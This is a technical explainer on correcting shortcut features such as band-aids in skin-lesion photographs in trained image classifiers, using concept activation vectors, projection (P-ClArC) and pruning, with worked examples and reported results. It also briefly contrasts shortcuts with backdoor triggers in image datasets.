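# Removing a known shortcut from a trained classifier by projection and unit pruning

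## What it means to correct a shortcut without retraining

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and any feature that correlates with the label will lower its error on those examples, even if the feature is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier's makers do not want it to use. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. Under its definition, a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Other authors use the terms "spurious feature" or "Clever Hans feature", the latter named after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.

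Post-hoc correction edits a trained network, with little or no further training, so that the shortcut stops influencing its predictions. The more obvious remedy is to retrain the network on better data.

### A classifier that relies on band-aids

The standard example uses ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, on this collection and reached a test accuracy of 82.15%. Some of the photographs show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion, and all of these belong to one class, melanocytic nevus, the ordinary benign mole. The band-aid is the artifact, meaning the concrete thing in the input that carries the shortcut. Treating it as evidence for a mole doesn't hurt the network's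 accuracy on this dataset, but could cause it to miss a melanoma that has a band-aid beside it.

Two details of the case vary between sources. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) write that band-aids occur "dominantly", rather than only, with benign lesions. The artifact is also rare in ISIC 2019. The annotations used in *ICON decomposition* (2026) mark 184 band-aid images, less than 1% of the dataset.

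In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) measured how much damage the artifact can do, using a related download from the ISIC archive in which it is far more common. Elliptical coloured patches, which they take to be colour calibration charts, appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a VGG16 classifier on these data, then cut patches out of benign images and pasted them beside the lesion in 361 malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions classified as malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with synthetic skin caused no comparable fall, so the drop came from the patch itself rather than from the skin it covered.

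Newer image features have not solved the problem. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) fitted a linear classifier to features from a large vision-language model, and inserting a patch still flipped the prediction for 74.9% of the malignant images that the classifier had got right.

### Cutting the network at one layer

To edit a network one needs a place to do it. A network computes in layers, so one can pick a layer, call it *l*, and cut there:

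```
image → layers 1 to l → activation → (edit) → head: layers l+1 to the last → class scores
```

The activation is the vector of numbers that layer *l* produces for one input, and each coordinate is a unit. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional layer, it is a channel, a grid of one filter's responses at every position in the image, which researchers often reduce to its maximum or mean. The head is the part of the network after the cut, which turns the activation into class scores. As long as no connection bypasses the cut, the head receives no information about the image except the activation. If an edit removed every trace of the band-aid from the activation, the head could not respond to the band-aid, whatever its weights.

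The simplest possibility is that a single unit in the vector is active when a band-aid is present. Pahde and colleagues note that this often fails because several units may respond to the same concept, and one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed what is now the usual alternative, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of units. They called this direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and estimated it from examples with and without the concept, using as few as 30 images in some experiments, without changing the network.

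If *a*(*x*) is the activation of input *x* and *v* is a CAV of length one, the product *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*) is the activation's component along the concept. Adding a band-aid to the picture should raise this number and ideally change nothing else. A single unit is the special case in which *v* has a one at that unit and zeros elsewhere. To test whether a layer represents the concept, *FastCAV* (2025) follows Kim and colleagues in requiring that a linear classifier be able to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of random images.

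Two kinds of edit can correct a shortcut without retraining: projection and pruning. Projection removes the activation's component along chosen directions, or sets it to a constant, and leaves the rest unchanged. Pruning sets chosen units to zero or to a constant, or scales them down. Both can also damage features that the classifier legitimately needs when the artifact shares directions or units with them, a condition known as entanglement.

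### Shortcuts and planted backdoors

Nauta and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, painting the patches out of benign test images. The network's prediction changed to "malignant" for only 21.1% of these images. Most of the time, other evidence was enough to keep the prediction "benign".

A shortcut artifact typically appears alongside valid evidence for the same class and adds to it, which distinguishes it from a backdoor trigger. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to training images from various classes and relabels them as a target class. The rest of each image still supports its original class, so the network can fit the new label only if the trigger overrides that evidence.

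Anders and colleagues showed the difference between a shortcut and a backdoor by using the same trigger for both. They added a grey square, three pixels by three, to images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For the shortcut, they added the square to a quarter of the airplane images and kept the labels. For the backdoor, they added it to a tenth of all images and labelled those images "airplane". They then trained a network on each version and looked for the altered images with a standard backdoor detector, which searches a class for outlying activations. The detector made no errors on the backdoor (an area under the curve of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance) but did barely better than chance on the shortcut.

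The distinction matters because several experiments on correction use a backdoor as a stand-in for a shortcut. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. One version had a green box inserted into a third of the training images of one class, and those images were relabelled as the other class. The other version had random background objects placed in half of the images of one of its ten classes, with the labels unchanged, which makes a true shortcut. Backdoors are convenient because the experimenter knows what the trigger does and its effect is large. But results from backdoors don't necessarily hold for true shortcuts, and it isn't obvious whether they make correction look easier or harder than it is. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a backdoor is easier to locate. However, in one of the FunnyBirds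 networks, ordinary birds of the target class also scored high along the green-box direction, so a backdoor may be harder to remove cleanly.

### What an edit changes and what it leaves alone

The corrected network computes *g*(*h*(*a*(*x*))), where *a*(*x*) denotes the activations for input *x*, *g* is the head, and the edit *h* is the only new part. Anders and colleagues say that projection *suppresses* an artifact, and reserve *unlearning* for methods that continue training, because projection leaves the weights fixed and the network therefore does not learn a replacement for the feature it has lost.

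Their toy example uses points in a plane, in two classes that differ in their vertical coordinate. Some points of class A also carry an artifact, which moves them far to the right. A linear classifier trained on these points learns a tilted boundary, because the horizontal coordinate also helps separate the classes. The correction sets every point's horizontal coordinate to the value typical of clean points in class A, so only the vertical coordinate affects the decision. It doesn't change the weight that the classifier learned for the vertical coordinate. If the artifact had been so reliable that this weight stayed near zero, the corrected classifier could not tell the classes apart.

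Even a perfect edit can therefore raise accuracy only to about what the same network already achieves on clean samples, meaning inputs without the artifact. The classifier of Nauta and colleagues found 0.886 of the malignant lesions when no patch was present, so completely removing the patch's influence would bring the 0.191 back to about that level. There is less to recover in the skin-lesion model from *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), whose accuracy is 79.0% overall, 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without. The shortcut may not account for all of that 26-point gap. Nauta and colleagues suspected that patches tend to appear in images that are easy to classify anyway. With the patches painted out, their classifier still got 78.8% of those benign images right, compared with 53.7% of the benign images that had never had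 a patch.

Anders and colleagues write that projection will not improve generalization, and that its strength is a fairer estimate of how well the model generalizes. That seems right for clean samples. The claim is too strong for an image of a melanoma with a band-aid next to it, because projection can restore an answer that the head could already give.

### Why edit, and what one needs to know first

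Bareeva and colleagues give practical reasons to edit a model despite that ceiling, rather than retrain it. Retraining and fine-tuning require the training data, which whoever runs the model may not have, and they take a lot of compute for large models. An edit takes little compute and can be made just before deployment or while the model is in use. Cleaning a dataset takes a lot of manual work and can introduce new biases. Retraining against a labelled shortcut can also increase the model's reliance on unlabelled ones.

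Retraining doesn't reliably remove a shortcut completely either. Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on images whose patches they had painted over. Pasted patches still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, perhaps because it had never seen coloured patches. Xiang and colleagues' method flagged 83.4% of the training images that contained patches. After they removed the flagged images and refitted the linear classifier, the rate of flipped diagnoses fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

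Editing is not necessarily better than retraining where both are possible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It trains the model further on generated images that differ from the originals in selected features. The study included projection partly because it requires so few resources.

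An edit also requires that someone has already found the feature and decided that it is an artifact, which takes knowledge of the field. Pahde and colleagues point out that a dermatologist's skin marker has a medical meaning but no causal bearing on the diagnosis. Someone must also have collected examples with and without the artifact, which Delzer and Bender regard as the main practical obstacle. Labels for the artifact rarely exist, annotating by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool they tried, which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions, struggled when there were very few informative images.

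### Four measurements

The first measurement is accuracy on clean samples, and any drop after a correction is collateral damage. Ordinary test accuracy can't replace this measurement, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same artifact in the same class. Delzer and Bender warn that test accuracy therefore overstates how well the model generalizes. For the same reason, Anders and colleagues expect it to fall after a successful correction.

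The next measurement is accuracy on artifact samples, which depends heavily on the choice of images. Naturally occurring artifact samples mostly belong to the class for which the shortcut gives the right answer, so a model that relies on the shortcut can score well on them. On the shortcut version of FunnyBirds, an uncorrected ResNet18, another standard network, scored 100%. Exposing the problem requires a poisoned test set, in which the experimenter has added the artifact to inputs of all classes so that it no longer predicts the label. Bareeva and colleagues superimposed a light reflection, another artifact in ISIC 2019, on every test image, and the accuracy of their VGG16 was 20.1%, against 79.5% on clean images. Where the artifact is hard to paste in, Anders and colleagues instead add its estimated direction to the activations. They acknowledge that the edit then removes the same direction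 the test added, so success does not show that the direction represents the band-aid. A related measure, common in work on robustness, is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and artifact presence where the model does worst.

Artifact relevance is the share of an attribution heatmap that falls on the artifact. It measures what the network bases its answers on more than the answers themselves. An attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation produces the heatmap by passing the class score back through the network, layer by layer, and dividing it among the input pixels.

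Finally, one can train a new classifier to predict from the edited activations whether the artifact was in the image. If no linear classifier does better than a constant guess, the edited activations are linearly guarded, but a head with several layers is nonlinear and might still pick up what a linear classifier misses. If a classifier does beat a constant guess, that doesn't show that the head relies on the artifact, since information can remain in the activations without the head using it.

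Bareeva and colleagues' results for the green-box backdoor show how misleading a single metric can be. After projection, the artifact relevance of their VGG16 fell from 22.7% to 11.8%, an apparent improvement, but its accuracy on artifact samples dropped from 27.3% to zero. Their ResNet18's accuracy rose from 12.1% to 100% on artifact samples but fell from 98.8% to 40.1% on clean ones. The two networks' clean accuracies after correction, 59.9% and 40.1%, add up to exactly 100%. This and the other scores fit the explanation that each network now predicted one class for every bird, and that the ResNet18 predicted the class from which all the artifact samples came.

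## Estimating the artifact's direction and choosing the layer

Projection removes only the direction it is pointed at, so a badly estimated direction leaves the artifact's influence in place and may delete something useful as well. The usual procedure for finding the direction has four steps:

1. Collect images that contain the artifact and images that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
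3. Fit a direction that points from the clean activations towards the artifact activations.
4. Check that the direction stands for the artifact and not for something that tends to accompany it.

### Natural subsets and generated pairs

The easiest source of examples is the dataset itself, where one can compare images that contain band-aids with images that don't. But the two groups also differ in other ways. In ISIC 2019, the band-aids appear beside benign moles, so if the clean set contains every kind of lesion, the fitted direction will partly represent moles.

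Drawing both sets from the same class avoids that problem, but the resulting direction may carry over poorly to other classes. Anders and colleagues tinted a fifth of the images of one handwritten digit and fitted the direction of the tint within that digit. When they projected it out for all ten digits, the benefit varied widely, and they suspect this was because the direction had been fitted within one class.

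Sometimes the artifact images within one class also share another feature. In ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, some pictures of stoles have rounded corners. Anders and colleagues found that all of these pictures show the same person wearing the same blue stole. No choice of clean images can separate the corners from the blue stole, because neither appears in the dataset without the other.

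Generated pairs solve this by showing the same image with and without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues made 1,000 pairs per artifact. For FunnyBirds they could render the same scene with and without the green box, but for ISIC 2019 they had to cut artifacts out of real photographs. They first fitted an ordinary CAV to natural examples, computed heatmaps of the pixels that its classifier responded to, and discarded by hand the heatmaps that highlighted the wrong region. They then used the remaining heatmaps as soft masks to blend the artifact into clean images of the class it normally accompanies, which gave them pairs for estimating a better direction.

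Pasting has its own flaw, because the artifact hides whatever it covers. When the green box covers the bird's beak, the two activations also differ in how strongly they represent a beak. Bareeva and colleagues rely on the large number of pairs to dilute this effect, which should work for features that the artifact hides occasionally. If it hides the same feature in most images, the average difference will include the loss of that feature, however many pairs there are.

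### Filter and pattern

Give each image a label *t*, equal to 1 if the artifact is present and 0 if not. The traditional method trains a linear classifier to predict *t* from the activation and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. This is the filter CAV. Most researchers use a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the two groups, but the algebra is easier to follow for ridge regression. It chooses weights *h* and an offset *b* that minimise

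```
sum over images of (t − h·a − b)²  +  λ‖h‖²
```

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. The solution is

```
h_filter = (C + λ'I)⁻¹ c
```

Here *c* lists each unit's covariance with the label, *C* is the units' covariance matrix, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ' is λ divided by the number of images.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the alternative, which they adapted from neuroimaging. The pattern CAV reverses the regression and predicts the activation from the label:

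```
minimise  sum over images of ‖a − t h − b‖²
h_pattern = c / var(t)
```

Each unit has its own regression on a single variable, so its slope is its covariance with the label *t* divided by the variance of *t*. If a share *p* of the images contain the artifact, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and the variance of *t* is *p*(1 − *p*). The pattern is therefore the mean activation on images with the artifact minus the mean on clean images, which can be computed without a classifier or any tuning.

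Up to a constant, the filter is the pattern multiplied by the inverse of the units' covariance matrix, with the penalty term added before inverting. This factor turns the direction away from combinations of units that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the artifact. That helps separate the two groups, but the resulting direction no longer describes how the artifact moves the activation. The filter and the pattern have the same direction if the units are uncorrelated and equally variable, and their directions converge as λ grows. Otherwise, the filter's direction depends on λ, which Pahde and colleagues count among its disadvantages.

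### An example with two units

Suppose that a layer has two units. The first contains the artifact's signal plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise:

```
unit 1 = t + n
unit 2 = n
```

"Noise" here means anything unrelated to the artifact, which could include a legitimate feature such as lesion colour. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the noise and gives *t* exactly, so the ideal classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1). Scaled to length one, the filter is (1, −1)/√2. But adding the artifact to an image changes only unit 1, so the true direction is (1, 0), which is also the pattern.

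The artifact's shift (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along the filter, so projecting out the filter subtracts (0.5, −0.5) and leaves (0.5, 0.5). The remaining shift has about 71% of the original length, and half of the artifact's signal is now in unit 2, which had none before. A head that uses either unit still responds to the artifact. Projecting out the pattern instead fixes unit 1 at a constant and removes the artifact completely.

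The filter works better for heads whose weights are proportional to (1, −1). Projecting out either the filter or the pattern makes such a head completely insensitive to the artifact. But the head was using unit 2 to cancel the noise in unit 1, and projecting out the pattern holds unit 1 constant, which leaves the noise from unit 2 uncancelled. Projecting out the pattern removes the artifact for every possible head, though it sometimes hurts performance on clean images, while projecting out the filter removes the artifact only for heads like this one.

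The example is a limiting case of one that Pahde and colleagues analyse. Their artifact also moves points along the first axis. Every point has independent noise of variance σ² in each unit, plus shared noise along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Among weight vectors of the form (1, *w*), the one that minimises the noise in the classifier's output has

```
w = − sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)
```

At τ = 45° with no independent noise, *w* is −1, as above. With σ² = 0.5, *w* is −0.5, and the estimated direction is still about 27 degrees off. *w* equals zero only when the shared noise runs exactly along the artifact's direction or at right angles to it. Pahde and colleagues prove that reducing the noise in this way improves the expected objective of logistic regression and, given enough samples, of a support vector machine.

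Differences in scale between units cause a separate problem. If one unit's values are multiplied by 1,000, the artifact's shift in that unit and the pattern's entry for it both grow by the same factor. But the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks by that factor, because a smaller weight now has the same effect. Rescaling the units before fitting helps, though Pahde and colleagues note that people commonly skip this step when training CAVs.

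### How close the estimates come

Measuring the error in real networks requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues defined it separately for each image, as the activation with the artifact minus the activation without it. They averaged the cosine similarity between this difference and the CAV over images. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their artifacts were a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and extra brightness in 20% of the images from one age group in a set of children's hand X-rays. They also used a version of FunnyBirds in which a single body part defines each class.

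The pattern was better aligned with the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets, although the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. High classification accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a direction is correct. On FunnyBirds, most of the filters classified more than 90% of unseen images correctly despite pointing in the wrong direction.

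The pattern was also more robust when Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of artifact images, or labelled a growing share of clean images as artifact images. Mislabelling may matter less because, if the mislabelled images are a random sample of clean ones, they move the artifact group's mean straight towards the clean mean. This shortens the difference-of-means vector without changing its direction.

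Bareeva and colleagues repeated the comparison with both natural and generated examples. For generated pairs in ResNet18, the pattern's cosine similarity was 0.824 on FunnyBirds, against 0.101 for the filter. On ISIC 2019, with the light reflection as the artifact, it was 0.617 against 0.343. Results for three networks vary a great deal more:

| Network and artifact | Pattern, generated pairs | Pattern, natural images | Filter, generated pairs | Filter, natural images |
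|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, green box | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| ResNet18, reflection | 0.617 | 0.469 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| ResNet18, band-aid | 0.406 | 0.166 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| VGG16, green box | 0.779 | 0.345 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| VGG16, reflection | 0.919 | 0.885 | 0.180 | 0.430 |
| VGG16, band-aid | 0.588 | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.235 |
| EfficientNet-B0, green box | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
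| EfficientNet-B0, reflection | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.093 | 0.424 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.454 | −0.077 | 0.054 | 0.080 |

Generated pairs improved the pattern in every row, but the comparison favours them because the reference directions also come from pasted artifacts. In EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, the pattern from natural band-aid images scored slightly worse than an uninformative direction would. Perhaps other differences between the two groups of photographs outweighed the band-aid's effect. A pasted band-aid may also change the activation differently from a real one, in which case the low score is partly due to the reference.

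Projecting out a direction whose cosine similarity with a shift is *s* leaves √(1 − *s*²) of the shift's length. For the green box in ResNet18, 57% remains with the pattern and 99.5% with the filter. For the band-aid, 91% remains even with the better direction. These figures make projection look less effective than it is. With generated pairs, the pattern is the average of the individual shifts, so projecting it out removes the average shift entirely. The remainder differs from image to image, and the head may or may not respond to it. A low score with generated pairs still means that the artifact moves different images in different directions, so no single direction will capture most of the shift.

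Pahde and colleagues tested whether a better direction leads to a better correction by fine-tuning networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, so their evidence for projection is indirect. With the timestamp on every test image, VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 36% after correction with a support vector machine's filter, and to 69% with the pattern. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 81% with the filter and 80% with the pattern. For real band-aids the two performed similarly, raising accuracy from 75% to 78% with the filter and 79% with the pattern. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) report that the pattern did worse on brightened X-rays, where a corrected ResNet18 reached 67% with the pattern and 74% with a logistic-regression filter. They suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artifact's direction.

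The filter is still the better choice for deciding whether an image contains the artifact, because it is trained to separate images with the artifact from those without it. A correction that runs only when the artifact is present can use the filter to detect the artifact and the pattern to remove it.

### Which layer to edit

A single direction can represent an artifact well only if the artifact shifts the activation in roughly the same way in every image. Whether it does depends on the layer. An artifact that always occupies the same pixels in the same colours changes the input in a nearly constant way, so a direction in the earliest layers can capture it. A mannequin's head changes different pixels in each image because its position and pose vary. Its shift becomes consistent only in later layers, where the network responds to a head similarly wherever it appears.

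The original ImageNet experiments fit this account. Anders and colleagues fitted CAVs at the input of a VGG-16 and at layers 4 and 10 of its convolutional part. Many laptop pictures show the same digitally rendered lid from the same angle. A heatmap of the CAV's classifier traced the lid's outline at layer 4, but only the corners stood out at layer 10. The heatmaps for a grey border around photographs of mountain bikes changed similarly. The layer-4 heatmap for mannequin heads in pictures of stoles covered both the head and the stole, while the layer-10 heatmap covered almost only the head. The heatmaps for bare torsos in pictures of swimming trunks were diffuse at layer 4 and distinct at layer 10.

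This evidence is from 2020, concerns one network and consists largely of a few heatmaps per artifact. The same work provides some numerical support from fine-tuning the network to ignore each CAV. The network resisted a jigsaw-puzzle pattern best when this was done at the input, and the mannequin head best when it was done at layer 10.

A study of shortcut localisation from October 2025 found that shortcuts are not localised in any single layer. This is compatible with one layer giving the cleanest direction for an artifact, since many layers may still help to compute the shortcut and act on it. Editing one layer can still be useful because the head receives only the edited activation. But if no layer contains the whole shortcut, choosing the right layer cannot guarantee a complete correction. The layers before the edit still compute the artifact's features, and the layers after it can rebuild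 the shortcut from whatever the projection missed.

Researchers have mostly worked near the output. Bareeva and colleagues made all their corrections after the last convolutional layer. In the earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues tested every convolutional layer of VGG16, and the pattern consistently outperformed the filter in layers close to the output. Late layers suit variable artifacts such as band-aids, but the ImageNet results don't suggest that they suit a fixed watermark. In a ResNet, the correction should also come after a complete block, because otherwise the skip connections can carry information about the artifact past it.

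With generated pairs, one can choose the layer largely by experiment. One computes the average cosine similarity at several layers, applies the correction at the most promising ones, and compares accuracy on clean and poisoned images. Without pairs, the choice depends more on the checks below.

### Checking the direction

The most direct way to check what a CAV represents is to compute a heatmap for it. Anders and colleagues discard all layers after the one where the CAV was fitted, attach the CAV's linear classifier as the new output, and run layer-wise relevance propagation on its score. If the CAV represents a band-aid, the heatmap should highlight the band-aid. For digits tinted blue, most of the relevance fell on the red and green colour channels, which is correct because tinting a white digit blue lowers its red and green values.

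A direction's heatmap can look right even when the direction is wrong. For the stoles with rounded corners, the CAV's heatmap highlighted the corners at both layers. But after projection at layer 10, mainly the blue stole lost relevance for the class score, while the corners gained relevance. It's therefore worth also comparing heatmaps of the class score before and after the correction. Pasting rounded corners onto pictures of other stoles would have made it harder for the direction to pick up the blue stole.

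Another check is to replace the CAV with a random direction. When Anders and colleagues did this on the tinted digits, projecting out the random direction lowered accuracy in every condition, whereas projecting out the fitted CAV raised it on poisoned images. This shows that the improvement didn't come from projecting out just any direction, but the CAV could still represent something correlated with the artifact. A related precaution is to refit the CAV many times on different random subsets of the examples. Pahde and colleagues did this 500 times per concept when they tested whether class scores were sensitive to the concept.

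Another check is to add the CAV to the activations of ordinary images and watch the class scores. Anders and colleagues added the mannequin-head direction at layer 4 for images from 100 ImageNet classes. They divided each image's scores by the largest absolute score, so that the maximum is 1. The average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and that of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The direction clearly contained something that the network associates with stoles, but a direction that represented the stole instead of the mannequin would also have passed this check, so it has to be combined with the heatmap.

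The class-score check can fail with a filter CAV. Pahde and colleagues constructed a classifier in two dimensions that was insensitive to an artifact. Its measured sensitivity was correctly zero along the pattern, but it was positive or negative along the filter, depending on the angle of the noise, because the filter also contained other components to which the classifier responded.

When pairs are available, the most informative test is to hold some out of the fit, paste the artifact into those images, apply the projection, and measure how much the class scores still change. Unlike adding the CAV, this test doesn't assume that the estimated direction is correct.

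## Projecting the artifact out of the activations

Once someone has chosen a direction and a layer, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how far an activation lies from a typical clean one along the artifact's direction and subtracts that amount.

### The formula

Let *a* be the activation, *v* the CAV scaled to length one, and *z* the mean activation of a set of clean images. The edited activation is

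```
h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)
```

Reading from right to left, the steps are:

1. Subtract *z* from *a* to get the activation's offset from the clean mean.
2. Multiply by *v*ᵀ, which gives a single number, the size of the offset along *v*.
3. Multiply *v* by that number to get the part of the offset that lies along *v*.
4. Subtract that part from *a*.

The component along *v* now equals *v*ᵀ*z* for every input, with or without a band-aid, so the head can't use it to tell inputs apart. The components orthogonal to *v* don't change.

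Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula as the smallest change that does this job. Among all activations *p* whose component along *v* has the clean value, they look for the one closest to *a*:

```
minimise ‖p − a‖²   subject to   vᵀ(p − z) = 0
```

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives *p* = *a* − λ*v*, so the change is parallel to *v*. The constraint then requires λ = *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*), which gives the formula above. "Smallest" refers to Euclidean distance between activations, and a small change by that measure can still change the head's prediction.

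Only the component of *z* along *v* matters. Anders and colleagues set it to its mean over the clean images in the artifact's class. Zero would be simpler, but clean images may never produce that value. Using the mean of the artifact images would give every image the component typical of a band-aid, which would bias the head towards "mole" on all of them. Delzer and Bender explain that this version therefore needs further training. The clean mean needs none as long as the artifact appeared in only one class, because the shortcut boundary and the ideal one then agree on clean samples.

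Reversing *v* does not change the result, because *v* appears twice in the formula. This is useful when neither version of a feature counts as its absence, as with the colour casts of tissue slides from two hospitals. The only choice is which hospital supplies *z*, and Delzer and Bender treated this choice as a setting to tune.

### An example with numbers

For example, a layer might have two units, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 0). The head adds the two units' activations and subtracts 2. A positive score means "mole" and a negative one means "melanoma". The clean value along *v* is *v* · *z* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

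| Image | Activation | Component along *v* | Edited activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with band-aid | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (0.2, 0.6) | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Mole without band-aid | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 | (1.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | −0.9 |

The melanoma's component along *v* is 3.0 above the clean value. Subtracting 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (0.2, 0.6), and the head now gives the right answer. The mole's component is also above the clean value, by 1.0, but this excess comes from the mole itself, since the photograph contains no band-aid. The formula removes the excess regardless of its source, so the edit subtracts (0.6, 0.8) and a correct prediction becomes wrong.

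The mole's second unit also ends up at −0.3. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A head that follows such a layer received no negative inputs during training, so its response to them is untested.

### Folding the edit into the next layer

If the next operation is linear, the edit doesn't need a layer of its own. For a head with weights *w* and bias *b*, substituting *h*(*a*) for *a* and collecting terms gives new weights and a new bias:

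```
w′ = w − v(vᵀw)
b′ = b + (vᵀw)(vᵀz)
```

In the example, *v*ᵀ*w* = 1.4, so the new weights are (0.16, −0.12) and the new bias is −1.16. For the melanoma this gives 0.16 × 2 − 0.12 × 3 − 1.16 = −1.2, as before. For a layer with many outputs, the same calculation applies to each row of the weight matrix. The folded network has the same architecture as the original and takes no longer to run. If a ReLU or a pooling step comes between the edit and the next linear layer, the edit has to remain a separate layer.

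The folded weights also explain why the mole's classification flipped. The original weight vector had length 1.41 and pointed almost exactly along *v*. The projection reduces its length to 0.2, so the score barely changes with the input, and the bias of −1.16 determines the classification in nearly every case. A positive score now requires a value above 5.8 along the one remaining direction, (0.8, −0.6), where the melanoma lies at −0.2 and the mole at 1.3. The correction worked on the melanoma partly because the corrected head classifies almost everything as melanoma.

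### Several artifacts at once

For several artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues put the CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and project out everything they span:

```
h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)
```

Here *z* is the mean over images that contain none of the artifacts. The factor (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ accounts for overlap between the CAVs.

Projecting out several artifact directions one after another doesn't work if they aren't orthogonal. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the clean mean is zero and the activation is (1, 1). The first projection gives (0, 1). The second gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first direction. The joint formula sets both components to zero, but in a layer with two units this makes every activation zero, so the head gives every image the same score. Real layers have hundreds of units, so a few directions are a small part of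 the space. They can still be important for classification, and clean accuracy tends to fall as more artifacts are projected out.

### What the method assumes

P-ClArC assumes that adding the artifact to an image moves the activation along *v*. It also assumes that the network represents everything else at right angles to *v*, so that clean samples all have about the same component along it. Anders and colleagues call this second assumption strong. If both hold, the edit turns an artifact sample's activation into the one the image would have produced without the artifact, and leaves clean samples unchanged.

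If the first assumption fails, part of the artifact's shift survives, and if the second fails, clean samples lose information, such as the mole in the example. Bareeva and colleagues tested the second assumption by computing the component along a pattern CAV for 500 random clean images, using a ResNet18, and found that it varied considerably. For the light reflection in ISIC 2019, the clean images with the highest values had pale skin or white patches on the skin, which resemble a reflection and may matter for the diagnosis.

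They also compared artifact directions with the mean activation of each class. In an EfficientNet-B0 trained on the shortcut version of FunnyBirds, the direction of one background object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the mean direction of one class without the shortcut and −0.80 with that of another. Setting the component along such a direction to a fixed value removes much of what identifies those birds.

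Their toy model shows how projection can move clean points to the wrong side of the boundary. Clean points are centred on (0, 8, 0) for class 1 and (6, 1, 1) for class 2. One artifact moves class 1 points to around (1, 8, 8), and another moves them to around (1, 1, 8). The second artifact lowers the middle coordinate from 8 to 1, which is also how the two classes differ. Projecting out both artifacts largely erases that difference, and many clean points of class 2 cross the boundary.

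The second assumption can fail even when the direction is estimated perfectly, because a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) made a digital timestamp into a shortcut for the ImageNet class "tench", a fish. Projecting the timestamp out reduced accuracy on classes that need similar features, such as "digital clock", because P-ClArC applies the same edit to every image.

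### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues started with coloured MNIST, the tinted digits. They projected out the tint's direction either at the input of a small convolutional network or after its first convolutional layer. They then tested the network with none, half or all of the test images tinted. On tinted images, the corrected network was more accurate on average than the original.

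Projecting out the random control vector reduced accuracy far below the original network's. The paper attributes this to the arbitrariness of the projection, but the size of the fall is odd. A colour image of a digit has 2,352 input values, and a random direction of length one should account for only a tiny share of their variation. A vector with the wrong length, or with only positive entries, could reduce accuracy much more. The comparison with the uncorrected network is therefore better evidence than the comparison with the random vector.

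On ImageNet, adding the mannequin-head direction at layer 4 lowered the correct class's mean normalised score to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" to 0.53. With the projection, these scores were 0.87 and 0.11, close to the 0.91 and 0.11 for unaltered images. On ordinary images, the projection changed the mean scores by no more than 0.03. This is encouraging, but these are means over 100 classes, so the score for an individual class could have changed more.

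The most impressive recovery was at layer 4, where the direction's heatmap covered the stole as well as the mannequin's head, so the direction partly represented stoles themselves. At layer 10, where the heatmap covered almost only the head, adding the direction didn't even push "stole" above the correct class.

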